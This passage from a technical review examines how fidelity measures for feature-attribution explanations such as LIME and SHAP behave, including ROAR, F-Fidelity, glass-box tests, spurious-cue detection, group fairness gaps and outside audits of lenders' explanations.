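ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids testing the model on inputs unlike its training data. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the tester explains every training image, alters the most important pixels in each, and trains a new network with the same design and starting weights on the altered images. The fidelity score is how much less accurate the new network is than the old one. A large drop means the explanation method found pixels that carried important information.

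ROAR measures how much information remains in the altered data, using a newly trained model instead of the one being explained. As with the copied feature discussed earlier, the new model may do just as well with a duplicate of what was removed, so a correct explanation of the original model can get a bad score. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't score the explanation of a single prediction, and it requires new training runs for every method.

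The altered pixels can themselves reveal an image's class. Suppose an explanation method correctly highlights giraffes and crocodiles, and the tester blacks out the highlighted pixels. The holes are tall in giraffe photographs and wide in crocodile photographs, so a new network trained on the altered photographs can learn to classify them by the shape of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR wrongly gives the method a poor score. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) attributes the discovery of this leak to Rong and colleagues.

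### Checking whether the measures are reliable

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, which distinguishes a measure's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). They couldn't check validity because nobody knew the correct explanations. But an unreliable measure can't be valid, so they checked reliability.

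They trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They explained its predictions with a version of SHAP for neural networks and three other methods that need access to the network. As a control, they used an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the photograph without using the network. They then calculated AOPC on all 10,000 test images, replacing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

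In a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, the best method depended on the colours that replaced them. SHAP did best with random colours, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input did best with average colours. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should keep the output high if the explanation is good, reversed the ranking. An edge detector was now among the top two, although it can't explain the network.

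Part of the reason is that the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information that the network uses. Replacing the pixels along an edge in the same way also removes little, because the edge remains visible with a different contrast.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the measures ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement among judges, and treated each image as a judge:

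$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} ,$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

The measures didn't agree with one another either. For SHAP's explanations, the correlation across images between AOPC and a single-pixel version of faithfulness correlation was 0.00.

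A low alpha could also reflect real differences in how accurate the methods are from image to image. If SHAP is more accurate than its rivals on frogs and less accurate on trucks, even a perfect measure would rank the methods differently on those images. The reversals are harder to explain this way, because the network, the images and the explanations all stayed the same while only the test changed. Tomsett and colleagues studied one small network and presented their results as proof that the measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

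*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the reliability tests to other measures for images. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) compares measures against the real fidelity of explanations, using a model for which that fidelity is known. Shanklin and colleagues quote its conclusion that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

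### What a model does with missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a removal test changes a single trained model's output, the cause is known to be the replacement of the features. They therefore reject how critics often frame the problem with these tests, which is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because the input lost information or because it looked strange.

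Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output also depends on the model's random initialization and on settings the designer chose. They imagine a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a program replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. The model never saw the mask symbol during this training, so its output for that symbol is largely arbitrary, yet every explanation depends on it.

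Their remedy is to train the model on both complete and incomplete texts. Each batch contains the original texts and copies that keep between 5% and 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed.

Hase and colleagues looked for explanations by random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. With the extra training, the average comprehensiveness of the results fell from 55.8 to 31.6 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The negative value means that the ordinary model was more confident when given a few words than when given the whole input. Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs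 make good scores easier to obtain, because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

The lower scores after the extra training don't show that the explanations got worse. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models for being "more easily explained". The remedy requires changing the model, so a lender could adopt it before putting a model into use, but an auditor with black-box access to an existing model couldn't.

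The study also made direct use of the circularity of these tests. A fidelity measure is a formula, so a program can search directly for the explanation with the best score. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The best method overall was a more efficient search, which starts from ten random sets of words and keeps any small change that improves the score. It was the only method that consistently outperformed random search.

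LIME wasn't designed to optimise sufficiency, so it is not surprising that it scores worse than a search that was. But when a program selects a set of words for its high score, that score isn't independent evidence of the set's fidelity. Hase and colleagues accept optimising these measures for models that have had the extra training. That is reasonable for someone who wants exactly what the measure defines, such as the few words that best preserve the model's confidence.

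### F-Fidelity and later repairs

Zheng and colleagues combined training on incomplete inputs with gentler removal. Their starting point was an ordinary measure called Fidelity, which is the loss of accuracy after removing the top $s$ features. An earlier repair, R-Fidelity, removes only a random fraction $\alpha$ of those features, so that the altered input stays closer to the original. F-Fidelity also fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with a share of up to $\beta$ missing, then limits the removals in the test to the same share. For an input with $d$ features, the fraction becomes

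$$\min\Bigl(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\Bigr) .$$

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, an explanation marks 400 as important, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. R-Fidelity removes 200 of the marked pixels, while F-Fidelity removes 100, the number the copy was fine-tuned to handle. Fine-tuning removes pixels at random, regardless of the explanation, so the pattern of missing pixels can't reveal the image's class as it does in ROAR. The same copy can also be used to test every explanation method.

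To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation they assumed was good and made six versions of it, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% replaced by noise. A sound measure should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation for tests that remove the most important pixels first, using the image classifier ResNet. A correlation of −1 means the order is correct, and 1 means it is exactly reversed.

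| Images and explanation method | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary Fidelity and ROAR ranked the versions nearly backwards, so noisier versions tended to score better. F-Fidelity got the direction right but not the full order. In the other three cases, R-Fidelity already ranked the versions perfectly, which suggests that removing fewer pixels accounts for much of the improvement. When the test instead removed the least important pixels first, all four measures ranked the versions correctly in all four cases.

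Zheng and colleagues also address how many features to remove. They consider an idealised model whose features fall into tiers, with equal influence within each tier, and an explanation method that ranks them correctly. They prove that the F-Fidelity score rises with $s$ until $s$ reaches the size of the top tier, and eventually falls. The turning point therefore indicates how many features matter most, even if the explanation's scores show no obvious gap.

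Detecting noise is a minimum requirement for a fidelity measure. The experiment shows that F-Fidelity can usually distinguish a good explanation from a version degraded by random noise. It doesn't show that F-Fidelity would correctly rank LIME against SHAP, because their errors aren't random noise. F-Fidelity also still tests a fine-tuned copy of the model. The copy is closer to the original than ROAR's new networks are, but an explanation that is right about the original could still be wrong about the copy.

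*DECAF* (You, 2026), a more recent proposal, addresses the problem that two output changes of the same size can mean different things. It compares an input with a version in which one factor differs. It starts both from the same uninformative state, reveals them step by step, and records the difference between their outputs at each step. If the final difference is large enough to matter, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, every earlier difference counts as fragility.

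The fraud check from an earlier section, which flags an order when exactly one of its two addresses is abroad, shows why this is useful. Suppose an order with both addresses abroad is compared with one whose billing address is at home, and the billing address is revealed first. While the delivery address still has its baseline value of home, the foreign billing address raises the output from 0 to 1. Once the delivery address is revealed as foreign, the foreign billing address lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two effects cancel in a Shapley value, but DECAF reports one as contradiction and the other as evidence.

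A study by You tested 72 image classifiers by changing the backgrounds of photographs. When the total change in output was nearly the same, DECAF's largest component matched the model's independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the size of the change alone. The second figure was bound to be low because these cases barely differed in size. According to the study, fragility doesn't identify a cause, since it might come from unrealistic inputs or from a model that is close to changing its decision.

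### A score that barely moved

An audit from August 2026 shows how easily a fidelity score can mislead. For *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify the severity of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the $k$ features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest with their averages and calculated

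$$1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon} ,$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered input and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, SHAP's score was 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82. LIME's was between 0.620 and 0.622.

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat score to overconfidence. They argue that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts them by a roughly constant fraction, whichever features are removed. But the score would also be flat if XGBoost relied on only a few features and both methods put those in their top three, because removing the other 79 would then change nothing. In that case, both explanations would be good. Removing three features chosen at random would help to distinguish the two possibilities, because it should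 leave the output mostly unchanged if the second is right.

The formula also contradicts the paper's interpretation of it. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a score near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. But the formula subtracts the relative change from 1, so a score near 1 means that the prediction hardly changed. When they removed LIME's top three features from a neural network's input, the score was 0.984, and they concluded that these features were important. By their formula, the prediction changed by an average of only 1.6%, compared with 16.1% when they removed SHAP's top three.

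This affects their final ranking. They average fidelity with robustness, which measures how little an explanation changes when noise is added to the input, and call the result a Trust Score. For the neural network, LIME gets 0.812 and SHAP 0.729. If larger changes in output counted as better, SHAP would lead by about 0.47 to 0.43. The study used only 253 records and audited 30 predictions, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how the two methods compare in general.

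### Can the purpose of an explanation settle the choice?

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to locate such disagreements. They write a fidelity measure as

$$\mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr] .$$

The first component, $\nu$, determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. The second, $\ell$, scores the model's response in each comparison. The third, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the scores into one number, usually by averaging.

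| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | Squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size removed | Fall in output, paired with total score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Fall in output, higher is better | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | All other features removed | Fall in output, lower is better | Only one comparison |
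| AOPC | Top features removed, at several set sizes | Fall in output, higher is better | Average |

The conflicts in this section fit the scheme. Occlusion and Shapley values swapped ranks when the comparisons changed. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret their score in two ways, which differ in the assessment. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

Measures of one concept can disagree because people define the concept differently, or because they agree on what to measure but make different errors in measuring it. Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement about fidelity has another source. Everyone involved accepts that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but it is unclear what that claim is. "$z_2$ is important" could mean that the output would fall without $z_2$, or that $z_2$ alone is enough to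 support it. In the toy model the first claim is true and the second is false, so no single measure could be right about both. They conclude that fidelity is incompletely specified, and that the intended use of an explanation has to determine which claim is meant.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They proposed completing it the same way in every setting, by asking whether an explanation is faithful to the chain of causes that people take it to describe. Shanklin and colleagues instead look for reasons specific to each setting, which may come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, or its purpose. They try this approach on the notices that lenders send to refused applicants. That setting supports some choices but leaves open how much to attribute to each interacting factor.

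The approach can rule out a measure that tests the wrong claim, but two defensible measures may remain, and a developer could then pick the one that makes its explanations look better. Shanklin and colleagues ask developers to publish their choices and their reasons, which at least lets others object.

Some disagreements come from measurement error rather than from differences in the claim being tested. A test that uses black patches to hide hair is clearly in error if the classifier mistakes the patches for black hair. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of what replaces a removed feature may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. The repairs by Hase and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues address the errors. They can't resolve the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which arises on the toy model even though all eight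 of its inputs are legitimate.

Shanklin and colleagues cite *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, *npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) as arguing for a formal specification of what an explanation should achieve. With a formal goal, anyone could check whether a method achieves it before arguing about which measure to use. It would also expose mistakes such as a score that runs in the wrong direction.

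A formal goal can still be the wrong one for the purpose. Finding the feature whose removal lowers the output most and finding the feature that best maintains the output on its own are equally precise goals, but they can pick out different features. In the toy model at (1,1,1), $z_2$ and $z_3$ tie under the first goal, while the second selects $z_1$. If the features were readings from three sensors, an engineer worried that one might fail would need the first goal, and an engineer who could keep only one sensor would need the second.

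## How do explanations do when the right answer is known?

The fidelity measures in the previous section depend on how the tester alters the inputs. Researchers can reduce this dependence by testing explanations where they already know the right answer. They can explain a glass-box model, which is simple enough to show how it makes its predictions, and compare the explanation with what the model actually does. They can also plant a flaw in a model, such as a reliance on a watermark, and check whether explanations reveal it.

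### Recovering the words a model used

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they tested it on glass-box models, which can be inspected directly. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to tell positive reviews from negative ones, separately on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They limited both models to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each prediction used. LIME then picked ten words per review. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both models and both sets of reviews.

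A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees. Suppose a tree classifies a review as positive if it contains "great" or "superb". If a review contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so single deletions don't show that either word matters. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its samples lack both words and the prediction changes.

The test was lenient in some ways. It measured recall, the share of the model's words that appear in the explanation. Recall doesn't depend on the size or order of the scores, and extra words don't lower it. If a model used three words and LIME listed all three among its ten, recall would be 100%. The models also took words as their input, so describing a review by its words lost little information. And a logistic regression is based on a weighted sum, like LIME's surrogate.

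### Reading the answer out of a neural network

In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang set a harder test, in which LIME and KernelSHAP had to rank the features correctly. A ReLU network follows a linear formula within each of many regions of its input space. Software can list these formulas for a small network, and the weights in the formula for an input's region serve as the right answer. Sun and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 20 units on German credit data, with a training penalty to control the number of regions, and explained 50 predictions by each network.

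Agreement with the right answer fell steadily as the number of regions grew. At 634 regions, LIME put an average of 12.8% of the top five features in the correct position, and KernelSHAP 18.8%. The two methods also agreed less with each other, giving the same position and sign to 82% of the top five features at 11 regions but only 24% at 634.

The most complex networks had overfitted, meaning they had learned noise in the training data and did worse on new applicants, so a careful lender would not have used them. Sun and colleagues reply that practitioners often use much larger networks, which have hundreds of regions and still predict well. The choice of right answer may also explain part of the decline. If a network has many regions, each can be small, and a region's weights describe the model only within that region. LIME and KernelSHAP sample from a much wider area. If the weights stop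 applying once income rises by 500, they are of little use to an applicant who wants to know the effect of earning 10,000 more.

Sun and colleagues also compared four types of readable model on ten public datasets. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature. EBM and GAMI-Net add terms for pairs of features, up to ten of them here. The fourth type was a ReLU network with a fixed penalty. The table gives some of the rank correlations with the right answer, weighted so that errors near the top of the ranking count more:

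| Dataset and model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Aquatic toxicity, ReLU network | 0.998 | 0.963 |
| Aquatic toxicity, GAM | −0.041 | −0.010 |
| Steel industry, EBM | 0.712 | 0.871 |
| Census income, GAMI-Net | 0.713 | 0.762 |
| German credit, GAMI-Net | 0.387 | 0.338 |

Neither LIME nor KernelSHAP was consistently better than the other, and Sun and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on either for high-risk decisions. They suggest that both did best on ReLU networks because those networks are made of linear pieces, while a GAM's curves are smooth.

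The result for KernelSHAP on the GAM is still surprising, because SHAP should recover each feature's contribution to such a model. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compared explanations with the true contributions in additive models trained on data about house prices, credit and criminal defendants, and on images of digits. SHAP beat the other methods on every dataset and model, often by several orders of magnitude. A correlation near zero on a GAM may therefore mean that Sun and colleagues' reference ranking doesn't measure the same thing as Shapley values. SHAP's success in the 2023 study is also less impressive than it looks, because for an additive model its formula calculates almost the same quantity as the true contributions used to score it. Every method in that study became less accurate as the number of features and interactions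 grew.

### One formula, several right answers

Knowing a model's formula doesn't settle how important each feature is, even if the formula is a plain sum. Suppose a lender scales income and age to run from 0 to 1 and scores applicants with

$$0.5 \times \text{income} + 0.1 \times \text{age} .$$

The average applicant has an income of 0.4 and an age of 0.4, and the applicant whose score is being explained has an income of 0.4 and an age of 0.9. Income has five times the weight of age, but her income is average, so its Shapley value is 0, while age gets $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.4) = 0.05$. The Shapley values show why her score differs from the average, while the weights show which change would affect it most.

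Which method does better can depend on which of these answers is used. One set of tests used 35 transparent models built from fourteen public tabular datasets. For linear and logistic regressions, the reference was the size of the model's weights, and LIME came closer to it than SHAP did. For decision trees, the reference was the set of features the tree checked on the way to its prediction. SHAP's top features were almost always correct, with LIME close behind. LIME did poorly on naive Bayes classifiers, whose outputs follow curves that a weighted sum can't match. For most models, the features LIME and SHAP scored highest were ones the model relied on, but both methods left out others that mattered, and their full rankings were often wrong.

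Interactions make it even harder to agree on the right answer. The toy model's formula is fully known, yet 0.4 and 0.2 are both correct scores for $z_2$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many reported failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers didn't state, such as the baseline. A glass-box test has the same weakness if its designers don't state which question its correct scores answer.

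These tests also use models that people can already understand, whereas LIME and SHAP are meant for models that people can't. If a method can't correctly explain a simple model, people have little reason to trust it on a complex one. Success on a simple model is weaker evidence of how the method will do on a complex one, especially given how quickly agreement fell as Sun and colleagues' networks grew more complex.

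### Huskies, wolves and snow

To test whether explanations expose a flaw, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

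They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered again:

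| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME seems to have helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, both mistakes pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it before seeing any explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The students also didn't judge a good classifier, so the explanations might have lowered their trust in one of those too.

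Ribeiro and colleagues found that explanations had a similar benefit with a flaw they hadn't planted. The newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but only 57.3% accurate on a new set of web pages about Christianity and atheism. After they removed many of the irrelevant words from the training data, a new classifier was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages.

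### Flaws that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a less favourable case. They imagine an engineer who checks a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

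To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did so for every cue. They then compared explanations using a measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives two methods' results for the tag on X-rays of hands:

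| Comparison | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's explanation of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Flawed and sound networks' explanations of untagged images | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network's explanation of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the tag can run an explanation method on a tagged image and see the tag highlighted. On an untagged image, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for the flawed network as for the sound one. Integrated gradients gives pictures that differ more, but the engineer has no sound network for comparison, and an untagged image has no tag to highlight. Both methods also risk false alarms, because they partly highlight the tag even when the network ignores it (last row). None of the methods reliably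 revealed the blur.

All the attribution methods in the study use gradients, so the figures don't apply to LIME or KernelSHAP. But LIME would also do poorly on untagged images, because it only removes parts of an image and would never query the network with a tag added. Adebayo and colleagues did add a tag in their own check, which needed only black-box access. Anyone who suspects a particular cue can run the same check without an explanation.

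Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and these are the medians:

| Help provided | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
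|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a map of important pixels) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (sensitivity to a concept the user names) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed classifier. Explanations were of some use to people without a warning, whose median rating of the flawed classifier fell from 4 to 3 with every kind of explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and those who saw influential training images also gave the sound classifier a 3.

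*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broad conclusion. It proposes another measure of whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue and argues that some explanations may be effective. The measure applies to all types of explanation.

### A highlighted watermark may mean nothing

A newer experiment tested more directly whether a model has learned to use a highlighted cue. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In one, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained with the useful cue relied on it. They had a 92% chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat on images like those used in training, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

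Clark and colleagues then explained the networks' predictions on the same photographs with and without the watermark. They used five methods that read the network's internals, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance with the watermark and about the average without it. The presence of the watermark accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a cue or as noise accounted for only 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, highlighted the watermark in much the same way.

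Some of these highlights may still be accurate. The networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when it appeared mostly on dogs, so it affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained with the watermark as noise may also have to detect it to discount it. Their results show that a feature can score high without carrying information about the right answer, though an engineer looking for a flaw usually takes a high score to mean that it does.

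They also found signs that the scores depend on how an image is stored. When they reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values, the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The baseline may be responsible, because a baseline of zero means black on one scale and white on the other.

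The experiment didn't include LIME. LIME could also highlight a watermark that the network doesn't use as a cue, for instance if the grey patch covering the watermark disrupts the network's prediction.

Tests with planted changes have also given mixed results for SHAP in language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to a language model's internal features, using pairs of texts that differ by one known edit. When the edit inserted something, SHAP ranked an affected feature above a random one 79% of the time. When the edit removed something, SHAP did so only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

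### Less accurate for some groups

A method can be accurate on average and still serve some people badly. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often an explanation's surrogate reached the same yes-or-no decision as the model. LIME's overall fidelity was above 85%, but it varied between groups. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the average and the group with the lowest fidelity:

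| Prediction | Groups | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The gaps were generally smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear surrogates suit it better. The group with the worst explanations isn't always a minority. In the income data, explanations for one sex scored 20.6 points lower than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the average. That sex must therefore have made up about two thirds of the sample, which in this dataset means the men.

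SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used all the features, because local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model at the input being explained. The zero gap is therefore not evidence that the individual scores are equally informative for every group. Gaps appeared when SHAP used only some of the features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

Uneven errors can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while the surrogates approve 60% and 56%. Someone who judged the model by its surrogates would see a difference of 4 percentage points instead of 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion, here 6 points, always equals the difference between the surrogates' average errors for the two groups.

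The size of such gaps depends on the data and the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites earlier research in which LIME and SHAP were significantly less accurate and less stable for minority patients. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) controls for differences between people by using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". If explanations of the two sentences differ in quality, those words must be the cause.

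Balagopalan and colleagues trained LIME's surrogates twice, giving extra weight the second time to the samples the surrogates had got wrong. For neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. They also trained fairer models, which reduced most of the gaps without closing them.

Changing the explanation method may not be enough, because some of the causes lie in the model and its training data. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated data to control those causes one at a time. LIME's gaps grew when the training data left out part of a disadvantaged group's range, when a feature affected the outcome differently in each group, and when the model lacked a feature that affected the outcome. The increases were larger for neural networks than for linear models. In real census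 data on income, the gaps were also larger when a feature's effect differed between groups or when the model lacked a relevant feature.

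## Can an outsider check that an explanation is true?

The studies in the previous section used models that researchers had built or could read. An applicant who is refused a loan has only a letter giving the decision and a few reasons, and a regulator or an advice centre may have a few thousand such letters. The lender controls the model, the explanation method and what is disclosed. A model's owner can make its explanations look harmless even when the model's behaviour is harmful.

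*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts adversarial settings with cooperative ones, such as an engineer debugging her own model, where everyone wants the most accurate explanation. A lender that expects an applicant to use its explanation in a discrimination complaint has reason to prefer one that gives her no grounds to complain. Concern for its reputation might keep the lender honest, but only if the applicant deals with it repeatedly and can test its explanations, and someone who is refused a single loan may never deal with the lender again.

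### How much choice the lender has

A lender can influence an explanation without falsifying anything, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction about a person's income. One version of SHAP gave a large score to the first of the twelve features, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactual explanations, gave its largest score to the ninth. On German credit data, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, and a lender could choose which one to send.

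The choice of model can change the explanation even if the decision stays the same. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In a test with one typical credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. A lender could have sound commercial reasons for using either model, so an outsider would struggle to object to its choice.

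A plausible explanation is also weak evidence that the model is any good. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. They found the SHAP explanations of the two classifiers hard to tell apart.

Once a lender has stated its baseline and how it fills in missing features, each feature has one correct Shapley value. Bordt and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which of two reasonable explanations is "more correct", because a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. That conclusion is too strong for explanations that answer a question this precise. The lender's freedom lies mainly in choosing the question. A regulator could reduce that freedom by fixing the baseline and the method in advance, but the lender would still choose the model.

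### Comparing letters

Applicants who can't see the model can still test an explanation by comparing their decision letters. Suppose a lender tells one applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 25,000 and two missed payments. If a second applicant fits that description but got a loan, the explanation is false.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many decisions this kind of check needs. They treat an explanation of the decision about applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ throughout that region. In the example, the region contains everyone with a low income and two missed payments, and the rule is "refuse". Anchors produces explanations of this form, and one can read a gradient as a linear rule that holds in a small ball around the input. The error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule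 is wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr] ,$$

where $x'$ is a randomly drawn applicant. The auditor picks the largest error she will accept, $\gamma$, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose error is at least that large. She has the decisions and explanations for $n$ random applicants and can't ask about anyone else.

Other people in the same region can be hard to find, especially when the rule has many conditions. If one applicant in 100 has a low income and two missed payments, 1,000 letters should cover about ten such people. But if the rule has ten independent conditions, each met by half of all applicants, only one applicant in 1,024 meets them all, so 1,000 letters should cover about one. With twenty such conditions, the auditor would need about a million letters to expect one.

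If the auditor finds only one other applicant in each region, she can combine the evidence from many regions to estimate the explanations' average error, but not how many applicants received a bad explanation. Suppose she accepts an explanation if it is wrong for less than 30% of its region. If every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region, all of them are acceptable, and about a tenth of her comparisons will fail. If a fifth of the explanations are wrong for half their region and the rest are perfect, a fifth are unacceptable, but still only about a tenth of her comparisons will fail.

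Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that such cases defeat every auditor. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random applicant falls in the smallest region, and let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of the auditor's two error margins, one for the threshold $\gamma$ and one for the estimated share. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of falling outside those margins if

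$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}} ,$$

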